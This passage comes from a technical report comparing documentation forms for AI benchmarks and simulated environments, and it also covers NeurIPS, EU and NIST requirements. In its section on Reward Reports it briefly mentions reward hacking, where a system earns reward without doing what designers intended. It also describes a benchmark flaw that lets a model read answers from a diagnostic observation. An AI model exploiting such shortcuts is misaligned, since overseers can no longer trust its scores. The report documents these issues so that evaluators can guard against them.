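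20 × (3 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/5 + 1/6) ≈ 35.3

The model succeeded 33 times out of 140, or about 24%, which is what guessing would produce. A user who saw only the success rate might conclude that the model could remember a little.

The datasheet omits a serious fault in the live environment. On six tasks, a diagnostic part of the observation still contains the answer after the cue has disappeared. A model that reads the whole observation can look up the colour or shape at every step and needs no memory. In a separate appendix, Cherepanov and colleagues advise users to remove this part and discard any results obtained with it, because nobody can tell from the score whether a model used the shortcut. The recordings don't contain the diagnostic part, so the datasheet is accurate about the data it covers. But someone could follow the datasheet carefully, train a model on the recordings, test it in the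 live environment and publish an invalid score. Makers who release both recordings and an environment therefore need to document both.

Copied documentation caused a smaller problem. The reward description in the RLDS files came from another project's template. It describes a reward of 1 on the final step of a demonstration, but the files contain a reward for every step. Cherepanov and colleagues point out the mismatch, but again outside the datasheet.

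### Tasks and their solutions

Embodied Agent Interface tests how well language models plan household chores. Li and colleagues took 338 tasks from the simulator VirtualHome and 100 from another, BEHAVIOR. Each task comes with an instruction, a formal goal and a sequence of actions that achieves it. These are ordinary stored data, so most of the template's questions apply as written. According to the datasheet, the researchers wrote the new annotations themselves in 2024 and ran the plans in the simulators to confirm that they reached their goals, which is much better evidence of quality than a general assurance.

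The answer about labels could still mislead a new user. It calls each task's label the "ground truth action sequence", which sounds like the only correct answer. But when a model writes its own plan, the software runs it and checks whether it is possible and achieves the goal. More than one plan can succeed, as in the delivery game, so a user who marked every departure from the stored plan as wrong would underestimate the model.

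Of the datasheet's 59 answers, 20 are a bare "No" and five are a bare "N/A". Most of these are harmless, even if they look careless. Seven of the 20 respond to "Any other comments?", and many of the rest are about personal data, which a list of simulated chores does not contain. For a question about confidential material, a correct "No" is a sufficient answer.

Three of the answers are harder to defend. Li and colleagues answered "No" when asked whether anything about the data might affect future uses and whether there were tasks for which the dataset should not be used. Yet they explain in their limitations section that the models receive lists of objects and relationships instead of camera images, and that the benchmark does not cover precise physical control. A high score should therefore not be taken as proof that a model can steer a robot around a real kitchen, and they could have listed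 this as an unsuitable use. They also answered "No" when asked about third-party restrictions, although they wrote in their answer about licensing that the dataset falls under the licences of VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR.

The datasheet barely covers the software that runs the plans. Li and colleagues modified both simulators, and for BEHAVIOR they wrote a version that tracks objects and their states symbolically. They mention this in their answer on what each instance consists of, and refer to two other appendices. That's an odd place for it, but the template has no better one. The datasheet also reports tests of 15 models, while the main paper reports 18, so the authors probably didn't update it when they added the last three.

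### Human judgments

The Minecraft tasks in BEDD are deliberately hard to score by program. In one, a player has to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, and no simple rule can determine whether the picture is good. Sixty-five crowdworkers therefore watched pairs of players, chose the better one and explained their choice. They made 3,049 comparisons. BEDD also includes 361 hours of recordings of people attempting the tasks.

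Since people supplied the labels, the template's questions about workers have substantial answers. Milani and colleagues name the funders, give the months of collection and report that players earned $20 an hour and judges about $15. The judges' hourly figure was an estimate, based on paying $3.75 for a comparison that was expected to take 15 minutes. According to another appendix, comparisons took 5.12 minutes on average, so the judges earned almost $44 an hour. A reader who cares about the quality of the verdicts would want to know that the judges took about a third of the expected time. Milani and colleagues did screen the judges with a Minecraft test, and they excluded people who, for example, gave the same answer every time.

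Milani and colleagues acknowledge in their datasheet that some players did a task incorrectly and that nobody checked the whole collection by hand. Other answers conflict with their own findings. They write that they know of no missing information, but their appendix describes episodes that lack the first five minutes and a video of more than three minutes with action labels for only 20 seconds. They also expect nothing in the collection to affect future uses, yet they warn elsewhere that a training algorithm might pick up on differences in how the videos were compressed.

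One of the most useful details is that a recording counts as a success if the player ended it by hand, without dying or running out of time. By that rule, 95% of the recordings are successful, including one that lasted less than two seconds and was probably a misclick. In 67 recordings of the cave-finding task, the player found a cave but carried on exploring, so the rule counts them as failures. These are only about 1.2% of the recordings for that task, too few to change the overall picture. But a developer who wanted to train an agent only on good examples would do better to check the published list of odd episodes than to trust the success marker.

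Milani and colleagues answered "No" to the template's question about recommended splits. This is correct for the videos, which have no fixed division. But their benchmark rules require researchers to test new agents on reserved seeds, which are listed in another appendix. A researcher who relied on the datasheet could unknowingly train an agent in the worlds meant for testing it. Milani and colleagues would probably have answered differently if the template had included a question about seeds.

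The datasheet also skips the questions about notification and consent, although 20 hired players and 65 judges contributed to the data. An appendix reproduces the job advertisement, which told players that the software would upload their play data and voice. The advertisement would have been a good answer to the question about notification. Milani and colleagues also state in the appendix that they will not release any voice recordings.

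### PRISM without a datasheet

PRISM consists of five simulated apartments and 300 household tasks. Some instructions are explicit, while others only hint at a need, such as "I'm tired". Lim and colleagues describe the benchmark as an executable environment that "does not conform" to Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. In place of a Croissant file, they list what they will release, under three sets of terms:

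- Anyone may use the code and evaluation scripts under the permissive MIT License.
- Anyone may use and adapt the task file if they credit its makers, under the licence CC BY 4.0.
- Only academic researchers may use the simulator and its 3D objects, unless they obtain a separate commercial licence for the objects.

This is the clearest licensing information in any of the five cases. A company can see that it may adapt the 300 instructions but may not run the simulated apartments they need to make sense.

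The paper also includes many of the facts that the template's questions don't cover. Lim and colleagues list all 21 actions with the conditions and effects of each. For example, an agent can open a refrigerator only if the refrigerator is closed and within 1.5 metres. Every episode has a limit of 60 steps. Before release, people carried out each task in the simulator to confirm that it was possible, clear and within reach.

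They are equally open about the help models received. In the main experiments, the simulator gave each model a correct list of the objects in view. When a vision model had to identify object types from images, GPT-5.2's success rate on a subset of tasks fell from 74% to 62%. Someone testing a robot that relies on its own camera would therefore know not to compare the robot's score directly with GPT-5.2's published 82.3%.

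A new user would have more trouble finding out who is responsible for PRISM. The documentation lists no maintainer, contact for corrections, version number or policy on errors. The template has questions about these, which apply to an environment without any change. When Lim and colleagues set aside the dataset format, they also lost a useful reminder to answer those questions.

Their reason is only partly convincing. The simulator is a program, but the 300 tasks are in an ordinary file that lists each task's instruction, apartment and the starting state of each object. Croissant could describe that file even if it could not describe the apartments. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) proposes a related format for evaluations.

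### Does deterministic physics make results reproducible?

Lim and colleagues write that all their results are fully reproducible because, in their simulator, "identical action sequences produce identical outcomes across runs and machines". The one exception they allow is that results may vary slightly if a company updates its model.

If the statement about the physics is right, anyone with a saved list of actions could replay an episode and check the verdict without paying to run a model. However, the list of released files includes no record of the actions that the seven tested models took. To check the published scores, a user has to run the models again, and they may take different actions even if the physics behaves as stated.

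Even small differences add up over an episode. If a model has a probability p of choosing a different action at each step, and the choices are independent, the chance that an episode of T steps will be identical is:

(1 − p)ᵀ

If a model has a 1% chance of giving a different output at each step, a repeat of a 30-step episode would come out the same only 74% of the time. With a 5% chance, it would come out the same 21% of the time. The average score may still be fairly stable, because a different route to the refrigerator can also succeed. Lim and colleagues reduced the risk of differences between runs by setting the models to pick their most likely output every time. But they used commercial models through an online service, and once a company withdraws a model, nobody else can repeat the test.

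The claim about different machines needs a separate test, which Lim and colleagues do not report. Cherepanov and colleagues describe the MIKASA-Robo-VLA simulator as deterministic for a given seed, but they found that its CPU and GPU versions produce different movements from identical actions. They ran their baseline partly on each version and have not measured how much this affected its score. The mismatch is a reason for caution about PRISM's claim, but it does not show that the claim is false, because PRISM uses different software. PRISM's makers also plan to distribute a finished program, which prevents some differences between users' installations, and many of its goals depend on simple states such as whether a lamp is on. Replaying a few hundred saved episodes on several computers and comparing the final states would test the claim.

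Perfect repetition would also not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. On the 90 longest tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%, a difference of two tasks. The standard error of GPT-5.2's score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 90), or about 4.2 percentage points. A deterministic simulator could reproduce the two-task lead every time without showing whether Claude would lead on 90 different tasks of the same kind.

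Some results may be hard to reproduce because the description is incomplete. Lim and colleagues report success rates of 74.0% and 62.0% on a subset of 45 tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 45 gives either figure. The subset may have had 50 tasks, since 37 and 31 successes out of 50 would give these rates, or the figures may be averages over several runs. A user who ran the 45 tasks once could not match either figure, however reliable the simulator's physics was.

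## Do forms written for evaluations describe environments better?

Makers who find the dataset format unsuitable, as Lim and colleagues did, can use other forms. Since 2022, researchers have designed forms for evaluations, benchmarks, a single model's results and systems that learn from rewards. The forms for evaluations describe the grader much better than a datasheet does, but none has a field for how an environment responds to actions. Forms from reinforcement learning and simulation research have one, although most omit the licence.

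Several of the names are easy to confuse. An Eval Factsheet describes an evaluation method, a BenchmarkCard describes a benchmark, and an EvalCard describes one model's results. Evaluation Cards, a separate project, joins records of all three kinds.

### Forms for a method and for a benchmark

The Eval Factsheet by Bordes and colleagues has 27 questions, some mandatory and some recommended, in five groups:

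- Context covers who made the evaluation, when, and for what purpose.
- Scope covers the abilities and properties it tests, and the kinds of input and output.
- Structure covers the source of the data and reference answers, the size and the splits.
- Method covers the judge, the procedure and how much access to the model the test requires.
- Alignment covers evidence of validity, baselines, robustness and known limitations.

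The questions about the judge fill the largest gap in the datasheet template. Makers state whether the result is decided by people, a comparison with reference answers, a running program or another model. If it is a model, they should also give its prompt, its settings and how often it agrees with other judges. The example for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, reports that GPT-4 is the judge, that it agrees with people 80% of the time, and that the makers swapped the order of the answers to control for a preference for one position.

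The makers of the delivery game could name their judge just as easily, but they would struggle to answer the question about design. Bordes and colleagues distinguish static from dynamic data, and "dynamic" covers tests that adapt to a model's responses, tests that a program generates, and tests that someone updates from time to time. The delivery game, which is dynamic in the first two senses, would get the same label as a quiz updated monthly, which is dynamic only in the third. Even MT-Bench is labelled dynamic in its factsheet, although it has 80 questions and the updates described there concern a leaderboard. The other two worked examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, so none of the three is an interactive simulator.

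*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset together with its metrics and the processing before and after scoring. Its card has 30 fields in six groups: basic details, purpose, data, methodology, targeted risks, and ethical and legal matters. Unlike a datasheet, the card has fields for the scoring formula, the meaning of high and low scores, baseline results and similar benchmarks.

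The example card for the bias benchmark BBQ shows how much a form's usefulness depends on how it is filled in. The card clearly defines accuracy as the percentage of correct answers, and the bias score as the share of answers other than "unknown" that match a social bias. Its interpretation field states only that higher accuracy means better performance and a higher bias score means a stronger reliance on biases. That field would have been the right place to warn that a model can lose accuracy through poor reasoning, the problem Desai and colleagues later found in BBQ's rankings.

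Sokol and colleagues interviewed ten benchmark users, eight of whom were PhD students or postdoctoral researchers, and showed each a card. Most liked the format, but more than half wanted an example from the data, and several asked for a comparison with similar benchmarks. For an environment, the equivalent example would be a recorded episode with the grader's verdict. The interviews are better evidence of what readers want from a card than of whether a card helps them choose a more suitable benchmark, because nobody had to choose a benchmark with and without a card.

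### Forms for reported results

A score depends on the model and its settings as well as the benchmark, so some forms are organised around results. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) provides a card that summarises one model. The card lists the types of input and output tested, the languages, and the results on tests of ability and safety, with the benchmark, metric and prompting method for each result. It also has space for risk assessments by outsiders and for footnotes.

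This makes some omissions obvious. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, lists 63 languages and eleven results on tests of ability, but its safety section is empty. For a test of whether the model calls software tools correctly, the card gives a score of 57.6 with "N.A" in place of the metric, so a reader can't tell what was measured. The form also has no field for which tools the model had or how many attempts it got, and these details matter more as tests become more interactive.

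Evaluation Cards, the project of Reuel and colleagues, combine three existing kinds of record. One describes the benchmark, in an extended version of the BenchmarkCard. Another describes the run, including who carried it out and with which software. The last describes the model. Every score then has a place in a hierarchy of five levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MMLU and its successors |
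| Composite | A named collection that presents several benchmarks together | The Artificial Analysis index |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring method | MMLU-Pro |
| Split | Part of a benchmark | Algebra questions |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Not every score belongs to a composite. The levels are useful when one report mixes several kinds of score. A record of GPT-4o's results from the HELM project contains five benchmark scores and their mean, 0.634. Evaluation Cards file the MMLU-Pro score of 0.713 with other organisations' results on that benchmark, and mark the mean as a summary so that it isn't ranked as a sixth benchmark.

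The hierarchy is less helpful for the delivery game. An agent's results under a 50-step and a 100-step limit would share the same family, benchmark, split and metric, although one is 60% and the other 100%. Readers would have to notice the difference from one of the four signals that accompany the scores:

| Signal | What it shows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the basic settings for repeating the test | No seed or hardware |
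| Completeness | The share of 28 fields that someone has filled in | Measures how much is documented, not how good the test is |
| Provenance | Whether the model's developer or an outsider reported the score, and which risks the benchmark carries | Relies on reporters to state their relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Whether scores differ by more than five points between settings or reporters | Ignores chance |

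For ordinary tests, the basic settings are the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. For agents, they also include the evaluation's plan and limits. Including limits is progress on reporting step limits, even though the plan and limits fields were empty for every agent result in the project's collection.

The fixed five-point threshold for comparability can flag differences that are due to chance and miss real ones. Suppose an agent delivers 80% of parcels in the long run, and two laboratories each test it on 100 fresh layouts. The standard error of each score is 4 points, and that of the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. The two scores will differ by more than five points about a third of the time by chance alone. With 10,000 layouts each, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.6. A four-point gap would then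 almost certainly have a real cause, but it would fall below the threshold.

The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind Evaluation Cards, keeps developers' results separate from those of outsiders. If nobody has published a score, it leaves the cell empty and never fills in an estimate. Leaving gaps blank makes sense for environments too, because readers can see that a step limit is missing but could mistake a guess of 100 for the real one. However, Evaluation Cards currently cover only language models, so they exclude the simulated robots and driving games in Gymnasium.

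### Forms closer to simulators

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) objected in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that datasheets and model cards describe things that do not change. A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings changes how they behave, which changes the data it learns from next. A Reward Report therefore describes a system in use and what it optimises, and its authors update it for as long as the system runs.

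The report has six sections: system details, the intent of the optimisation, the institutions and people affected, implementation, evaluation, and maintenance. Several of its fields suit an environment well. Designers describe the states, observations and actions, explain how they built the reward, and say whether the system has behaved unexpectedly. They also list known cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward without doing what the designers wanted. If they tested the system in a simulation, they describe the underlying model and its parameter ranges.

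Another field covers how far a test before release supports conclusions about the system in use. In it, the makers of the delivery game would have to admit that they had never compared their layouts with real streets. No question in the datasheet template would lead them to say so as directly.

Designers set dates for revising a Reward Report and name events that would trigger an earlier revision, such as a safety measure passing a threshold. A changelog records what they changed and why. Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for the chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project. However, many of the form's questions concern the public effects of a deployed system, such as how people can contest its decisions. The makers of a test with no users would have to skip these questions, and the form has no question about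 a licence.

*Apodex Discovery* (2026), by Wang, Feng and colleagues, takes a more technical approach. Its benchmark gives AI systems long research problems, such as designing the protein shell of a virus for gene therapy. A *manifest* fully specifies the environment, including the task, the measure of success, the hidden grader, the data, the permitted tools, and the limits on time, computing and tool calls. Each episode created from the manifest fixes its own data, seeds, budgets and difficulty settings. A record of the episode keeps every action, the resources it used, what it returned, and the final state of the workspace.

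The test runs from these declarations, so they are less likely to go out of date than a description written afterwards. Results in the same paper also show why the declarations should include the tools. On three tasks about viral shells, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.741 with the environment's specialised tools and data, and 0.716 in a general-purpose coding program without them. The gap was wider for predicting the shell's structure, at 0.657 against 0.595.

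A manifest is a poor substitute for a public document, though. Wang and colleagues hide the detailed scoring rules and the answers from the system being tested, so a public version would probably have to summarise the grader. The fields they list include a limit on tool calls but no licence, maintainer or version number, so even a reader with the complete manifest would not know whom to tell about a broken tool.

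Recorded episodes have guidance of their own. In offline multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn to cooperate from stored recordings without acting in the environment. Formanek, Beyers and colleagues (2024), in *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a four-part checklist for new datasets of this kind:

1. Explain why existing datasets are not enough.
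2. Name the environment and its exact version, say how to obtain it, and describe how the recordings were made.
3. Report the number of episodes, the spread of total rewards and the variety of the data.
4. Provide a lasting download link, a common format and a licence.

They back up the third part with an experiment. They took two published datasets from the same StarCraft battle, both labelled "Medium", and cut them down to 4,992 episodes each. The total rewards had the same mean, 12.05, and the same standard deviation, 4.36, and charts of them looked identical. Yet the same algorithm performed very differently after training on one than on the other. The explanation probably lies in a measure that few people had reported:

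coverage = distinct combinations of state and joint action / all recorded combinations

One dataset had a coverage of 0.83 and the other 0.10, so 90% of the second was repetition. Formanek and colleagues surveyed 13 earlier papers, and only three gave even the standard deviation of the rewards. The checklist would be a good supplement for makers of recordings such as MIKASA-Robo-VLA's, but it covers little about the environment itself beyond the version and basic properties such as the number of agents and the size of the action space.

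Earlier, ecologists had faced the problem of describing simulations. In 2006, Volker Grimm and colleagues published the ODD ("Overview, Design concepts, Details") protocol for agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals, such as fish or households, follow their own rules. Under the 2020 update, authors describe seven elements: the purpose and the real-world patterns the model should reproduce, the entities and scales, the order of events, the design concepts (which include randomness), the starting state, the input data, and the detailed rules of each process.

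An ODD description of the delivery game would explain the walls, the movement rules and the layout generator in enough detail for another team to rebuild the game. The element on patterns would also prompt the game's makers to consider what the layouts should have in common with real towns. But ODD has no place for a grader or a pass mark, because ecologists use a simulation to study the simulated individuals rather than to score an outsider's agent, as a benchmark's makers do.

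### Eight needs, nine forms

The table compares the original datasheet and the eight alternatives on eight facts that readers of an environment's scores need. "Yes" means the form has a field or instruction for the fact. "Partly" means a field covers part of the fact, or could hold it if the makers thought to include it.

| Form | Dynamics | Reset | Grader | Limits | Randomness | Versions | Licence | Maintenance |
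|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eval Factsheet | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| BenchmarkCard | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| EvalCard | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Evaluation Cards | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Reward Report | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
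| Apodex manifest | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Offline multi-agent checklist | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| ODD protocol | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |

Some of these judgments are debatable. Evaluation Cards get "Partly" for randomness because they record the model's temperature but not the environment's seed. A Reward Report gets "Yes" for versions because it has a changelog, although the changelog mainly covers the deployed system. A stricter reader might change several entries, but probably not the overall pattern.

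The reset between runs is the only column without a "Yes". An ODD description partly covers it by including the starting state. Each episode in Apodex Discovery gets its own data, which should prevent some leftovers from earlier runs. Bordes and colleagues say it matters whether a model's state carries over from one example to the next, but they mean the model's memory, not changes left in the environment, such as a parcel still at the door. Stored questions need no reset, which may be why most form designers didn't think of it.

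Makers could also complete all nine forms without reporting how much a new version changes the same agent's score or how often a grading program gives a wrong verdict. Eval Factsheets come closest to covering the second, with agreement rates for human and model judges. But judges can agree and still be wrong, and a faulty script that repeats the same wrong verdict on every run would show perfect agreement.

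No form has more than four "Yes" entries. The best combination for an environment is probably a datasheet for the licence and contacts, the relevant parts of a Reward Report for the dynamics and the grader, and a manifest for limits and seeds. Together they cover seven of the eight needs, and one added sentence about resets would cover the last. However, a small team that already finds fifty questions too many is unlikely to fill in three forms.

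### Should software write the answers?

One response to that burden is to let software do the writing. Gebru and colleagues opposed this for datasheets because they wanted the questions to make creators think about their data. *Auto-Benchmark Card* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) argues for it because writing a benchmark card by hand takes so much work that few people will do it, and those who document models often leave the sections on evaluation, limitations and risks blank. It cites a study in which only 14% of model cards mentioned risks, and 96% of those were identical. People who paste in a standard paragraph can complete a form by hand without reflecting on its questions.

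Their software, Auto-BenchmarkCard, works in three stages. It first collects material from a catalogue of benchmarks, the benchmark's page on the sharing site Hugging Face and the research paper. A language model then fills in the fields designed by Sokol and colleagues, and another tool adds likely risks from a standard list. Finally, the software splits the card into small statements, finds the passages most relevant to each one, and uses a program called FactReasoner to score the statement against them. A score near 1 means that the sources support the statement, near 0 that they contradict it, and around 0.5 that they do neither. The software flags low-scoring statements for a person to correct or a language model to rewrite.

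Hofmann and colleagues describe this check in detail but do not report an error rate for the finished cards. They also acknowledge that it can't detect omissions. If a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish with a few questions in Portuguese, a card that lists only Portuguese would pass. The check also can't detect errors in the makers' own description of an environment, because the software compares the card with what they published. A card for Gymnasium's Taxi game could have repeated the documented rules for rainy weather and passed, even though the program did something else.

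Similar tools have been tested more thoroughly. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, studied one program that writes model cards from a model's files and papers, and another that only rearranges existing cards into a standard order. The available results are these:

| Task for the software | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write and check a benchmark card (Hofmann and colleagues) | None reported | No error rate |
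| Draft a benchmark card from a paper (Sokol and colleagues) | Replies from 25 benchmark authors | 10 found the card correct or in need of only minor clarifications |
| Write a model card (Toma and colleagues) | 48 models | 26 cards entirely correct; the others had a median of one inaccurate section |
| Rearrange an existing model card (Toma and colleagues) | 48 cards | A median of 4.5% of the facts went missing |
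| Match different names for the same benchmark (Reuel and colleagues) | 200 names | 77.4% correct |

The second row is the closest available evidence for Auto-BenchmarkCard, since the cards had the same basic format. Sokol and colleagues conclude that authors largely confirmed the cards' accuracy, which is generous because only 40% had minor corrections or none. Others corrected dataset sizes, web links and descriptions of methods, or thought that the listed risks didn't apply. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, drafted those cards without FactReasoner's checks. Newer software may well do better, but Hofmann and colleagues give no figures to show by how much.

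The results of Toma and colleagues are more encouraging, but their sample favoured the software. They started with the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face and kept only 48, all with long, original cards in English. The software relied heavily on research papers, and its cards were noticeably worse without them. It also matched the human-written cards less closely on caveats and recommendations than on plain facts. Automation therefore seems to work best for well-documented projects and for the answers that need the least judgment.

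Even measuring the quality of a card is difficult. For *MetaGAI* (2026), two students of language technology independently scored 100 model and data cards for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.44. An error rate based on one person's opinion could be quite different with another reviewer. A study that checks separate facts, as Toma and colleagues did for rearranged cards, is therefore more convincing than one that assigns a general grade.

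Much of the dispute is about timing. The reflection Gebru and colleagues want has to happen while creators can still change their plans. Auto-BenchmarkCard works from a published benchmark, whose layouts, grader and step limit are already fixed. It can help someone choose among existing benchmarks, including those whose makers have moved on to other work, but it can't prompt makers to improve a benchmark before release.

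The makers of a new environment should answer the questions about purpose, validity and resets themselves while they design it. Just before release, they could also have software draft a card from their paper and code, and compare the draft with their own answers. If the draft says that the map resets after every episode, but the makers know that it resets only after every tenth, they have found a mistake in the paper or the code while they can still correct it.

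## Who requires this documentation, and how much of it gets written?

Few makers of public benchmarks are legally required to document them. The EU's binding rules apply to companies that supply AI systems, and the US standards agency offers only voluntary guidance. Benchmark makers face more pressure from conferences, which can reject their papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has had documentation rules for its datasets and benchmarks track since 2021.

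### The NeurIPS rules

When NeurIPS opened its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021, researchers submitting a new dataset had to include documentation and a plan for hosting, licensing and maintenance. They could choose the form of the documentation, and NeurIPS recommended four frameworks: datasheets, dataset nutrition labels, data statements and accountability frameworks. Reviewers were supposed to consider whether the documentation was complete.

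The track also accepted reinforcement learning environments, but its rules for them were mostly about code. Authors had to link to an open-source repository, choose a licence, and either use an existing framework or explain how to run the simulator. A paper on the delivery game could have met these rules without explaining what the game was meant to measure.

NeurIPS (2026) renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" and made the rules stricter:

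| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset | Documentation in any suitable form | A Croissant file with core and responsible-AI fields |
| Simulated environment | A link to open-source code | Documented code that reviewers can run when the authors submit the paper |
| Consequence of an omission | Reviewers take it into account | The organisers may reject the paper |

In a 2026 blog post about the new name, the organisers define evaluation broadly enough to include simulators. They want authors to explain which claims their work supports, under what assumptions, and with what limitations, whether the work is a dataset or an environment. A good explanation would fill one of the largest gaps in the datasheet template. However, it can appear anywhere in a paper and in any form, so a reader who wants to compare two environments may have to search both papers.

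### What goes into a Croissant file

A Croissant file is machine-readable and has *core* fields for the dataset's name, web address, licence, files and internal structure. If the makers of the delivery game saved their 2,000 test layouts, the core fields could give the download location and specify that each record consists of a seed, a list of wall squares, and the positions of the depot and the door. A researcher could then load the layouts without writing special code.

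Sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate the core fields automatically, but authors have to add the responsible-AI fields themselves. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines for 2026 include eight:

| Field | What authors provide |
|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps, quality problems and uses they advise against |
| Biases | Groups or situations that appear too often or too rarely |
| Personal or sensitive information | Details such as age, health or political beliefs |
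| Use cases | The concept the data measure, the evidence for this, and the uses for which it does and doesn't hold |
| Social impact | Benefits, risks of misuse and any safeguards |
| Synthetic data | Whether the dataset contains any |
| Source datasets | Links to the datasets from which this one derives |
| Provenance | How people or programs collected, processed and labelled the data |

The field for use cases is the most important one for a benchmark. Authors have to name the real-world concept and "provide evidence that the data reliably captures that construct". None of the fifty questions in the datasheet template covers this directly, and Bean and colleagues found such evidence in only about half of the benchmark papers they reviewed. The field's name, "dataUseCases", doesn't make these requirements clear, so an author who sees only the name in the file could reasonably enter just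 "testing language models".

NeurIPS provides a validator, but it can't catch that mistake. It checks whether the file is valid and sufficiently complete, and whether a program can load the data. Reviewers have to judge whether the evidence is any good. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, write that the organisers will flag missing metadata during review, and under the hosting guidelines an omission may be grounds for rejection. Authors therefore take a risk if they leave out an answer, but they may face no penalty for a weak one.

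A Croissant file also has no required field specifically for the dataset's funder, its maintainer or the wording of a consent form, all of which a datasheet would include. Like the datasheet template, it has no field for the scoring rule, human performance or the share of wrong answers in the answer key. Its provenance field does cover the instructions to annotators and how often the annotators agreed, which would help a reader judge an answer key.

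Each new dataset in a suite must have its own Croissant file, and a website should describe the suite as a whole. This is close to having one datasheet per component and a short one for the suite. The rules are less clear about older datasets in a new suite. The call for papers requires existing underlying datasets to meet the same guidelines, including Croissant files, but the track's 2026 FAQ exempts authors who only slightly process existing public datasets. Authors who are unsure would do best to include the files.

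### The exemption for environments

According to the same list, a benchmark that consists only of an environment need not follow the data-hosting rules if it introduces no new data. PRISM, for example, states that it is not a dataset. Such a benchmark must still follow the rules for code, and the organisers can reject a paper without review if reviewers can't get the code or run it.

The exemption makes sense for the simulator itself, since Croissant has no field for how a courier moves or when an episode ends. But the code rules call for "documented" code without specifying what the documentation should cover. A page of installation instructions might satisfy them, even if it omitted the step limit, the reset procedure and the grader's known errors.

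The boundary could also discourage teams from saving generated test data as files. The makers of the delivery game would be exempt if they released only their layout generator. But if they also saved the 2,000 test layouts as files, so that a later software update couldn't change them, those files would probably count as a new synthetic dataset, and the data rules apply in full to synthetic data. Filling in the eight fields shouldn't take long, but a team close to its deadline might leave the files out.

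NeurIPS lets authors keep part of a test private to prevent contamination, as long as they describe it in the paper and the public part is their main contribution. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, Canada's innovation department, argues that evaluators can substantially reduce the risk of contamination only by withholding a large proportion of the test. A benchmark that followed this advice could have trouble meeting the NeurIPS condition.

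### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act mentions datasheets in Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation that providers must prepare for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Where relevant, the provider must describe its training data "in terms of datasheets", including where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it.

The item about testing requires the provider to describe its validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the data used in them and its measures of accuracy, and to include dated and signed test reports. It doesn't mention datasheets, so a short description of the test data might be enough where training data would need a datasheet.

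Annex IV does not mention simulated environments. A company that tested a high-risk system in a simulator would presumably have to describe the simulator as part of its testing procedures, but the annex doesn't specify how thoroughly. If a regulator asked for the simulator's step limit and known bugs, the company could argue that it had already described its procedures without them.

The law has two further limits as a way to improve benchmark documentation. The duty to document falls on the company that supplies the AI system, so a university team that publishes a benchmark doesn't take on that duty when a company uses it. The company prepares the documentation for the authorities to inspect and doesn't have to publish it, so other users of the same benchmark may never see it.

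These duties are also not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions. For simulator tests, external validity is arguably more demanding than anything in Annex IV, because a company would need evidence that the simulator resembles the world well enough.

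### What American guidance asks for

On 30 January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2, titled *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) confirms the number and title, but Reuel and colleagues cite the document as "Managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models", which could send a reader to the wrong guidance.

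The draft is for people who run tests, including tests of AI agents, and following it is voluntary. It covers how to choose a benchmark, how to run it, and how to analyse and report the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the practices one by one. On reporting, they include:

- Statistical analysis that estimates how uncertain the results are.
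- Details of the evaluation, with both overall scores and results for individual test items.
- Transcripts of what the model did, which the draft describes as an emerging practice.
- Claims with suitable qualifications.

The draft also asks evaluators to document settings such as the number of attempts at each item, which a datasheet written at release can't contain.

The Princeton researchers argue that the draft should go further and treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. They tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, usually giving each task five attempts, and found that the same agent often gets different results on the same task under identical conditions. The delivery game shows why this matters. Suppose two agents each deliver 70% of the 2,000 parcels. The first always fails on the same 600 layouts. The second has a 70% chance on every layout, independently each time. Over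 five runs, the first succeeds every time on 1,400 layouts, while the second can expect to do so on only:

2,000 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 336

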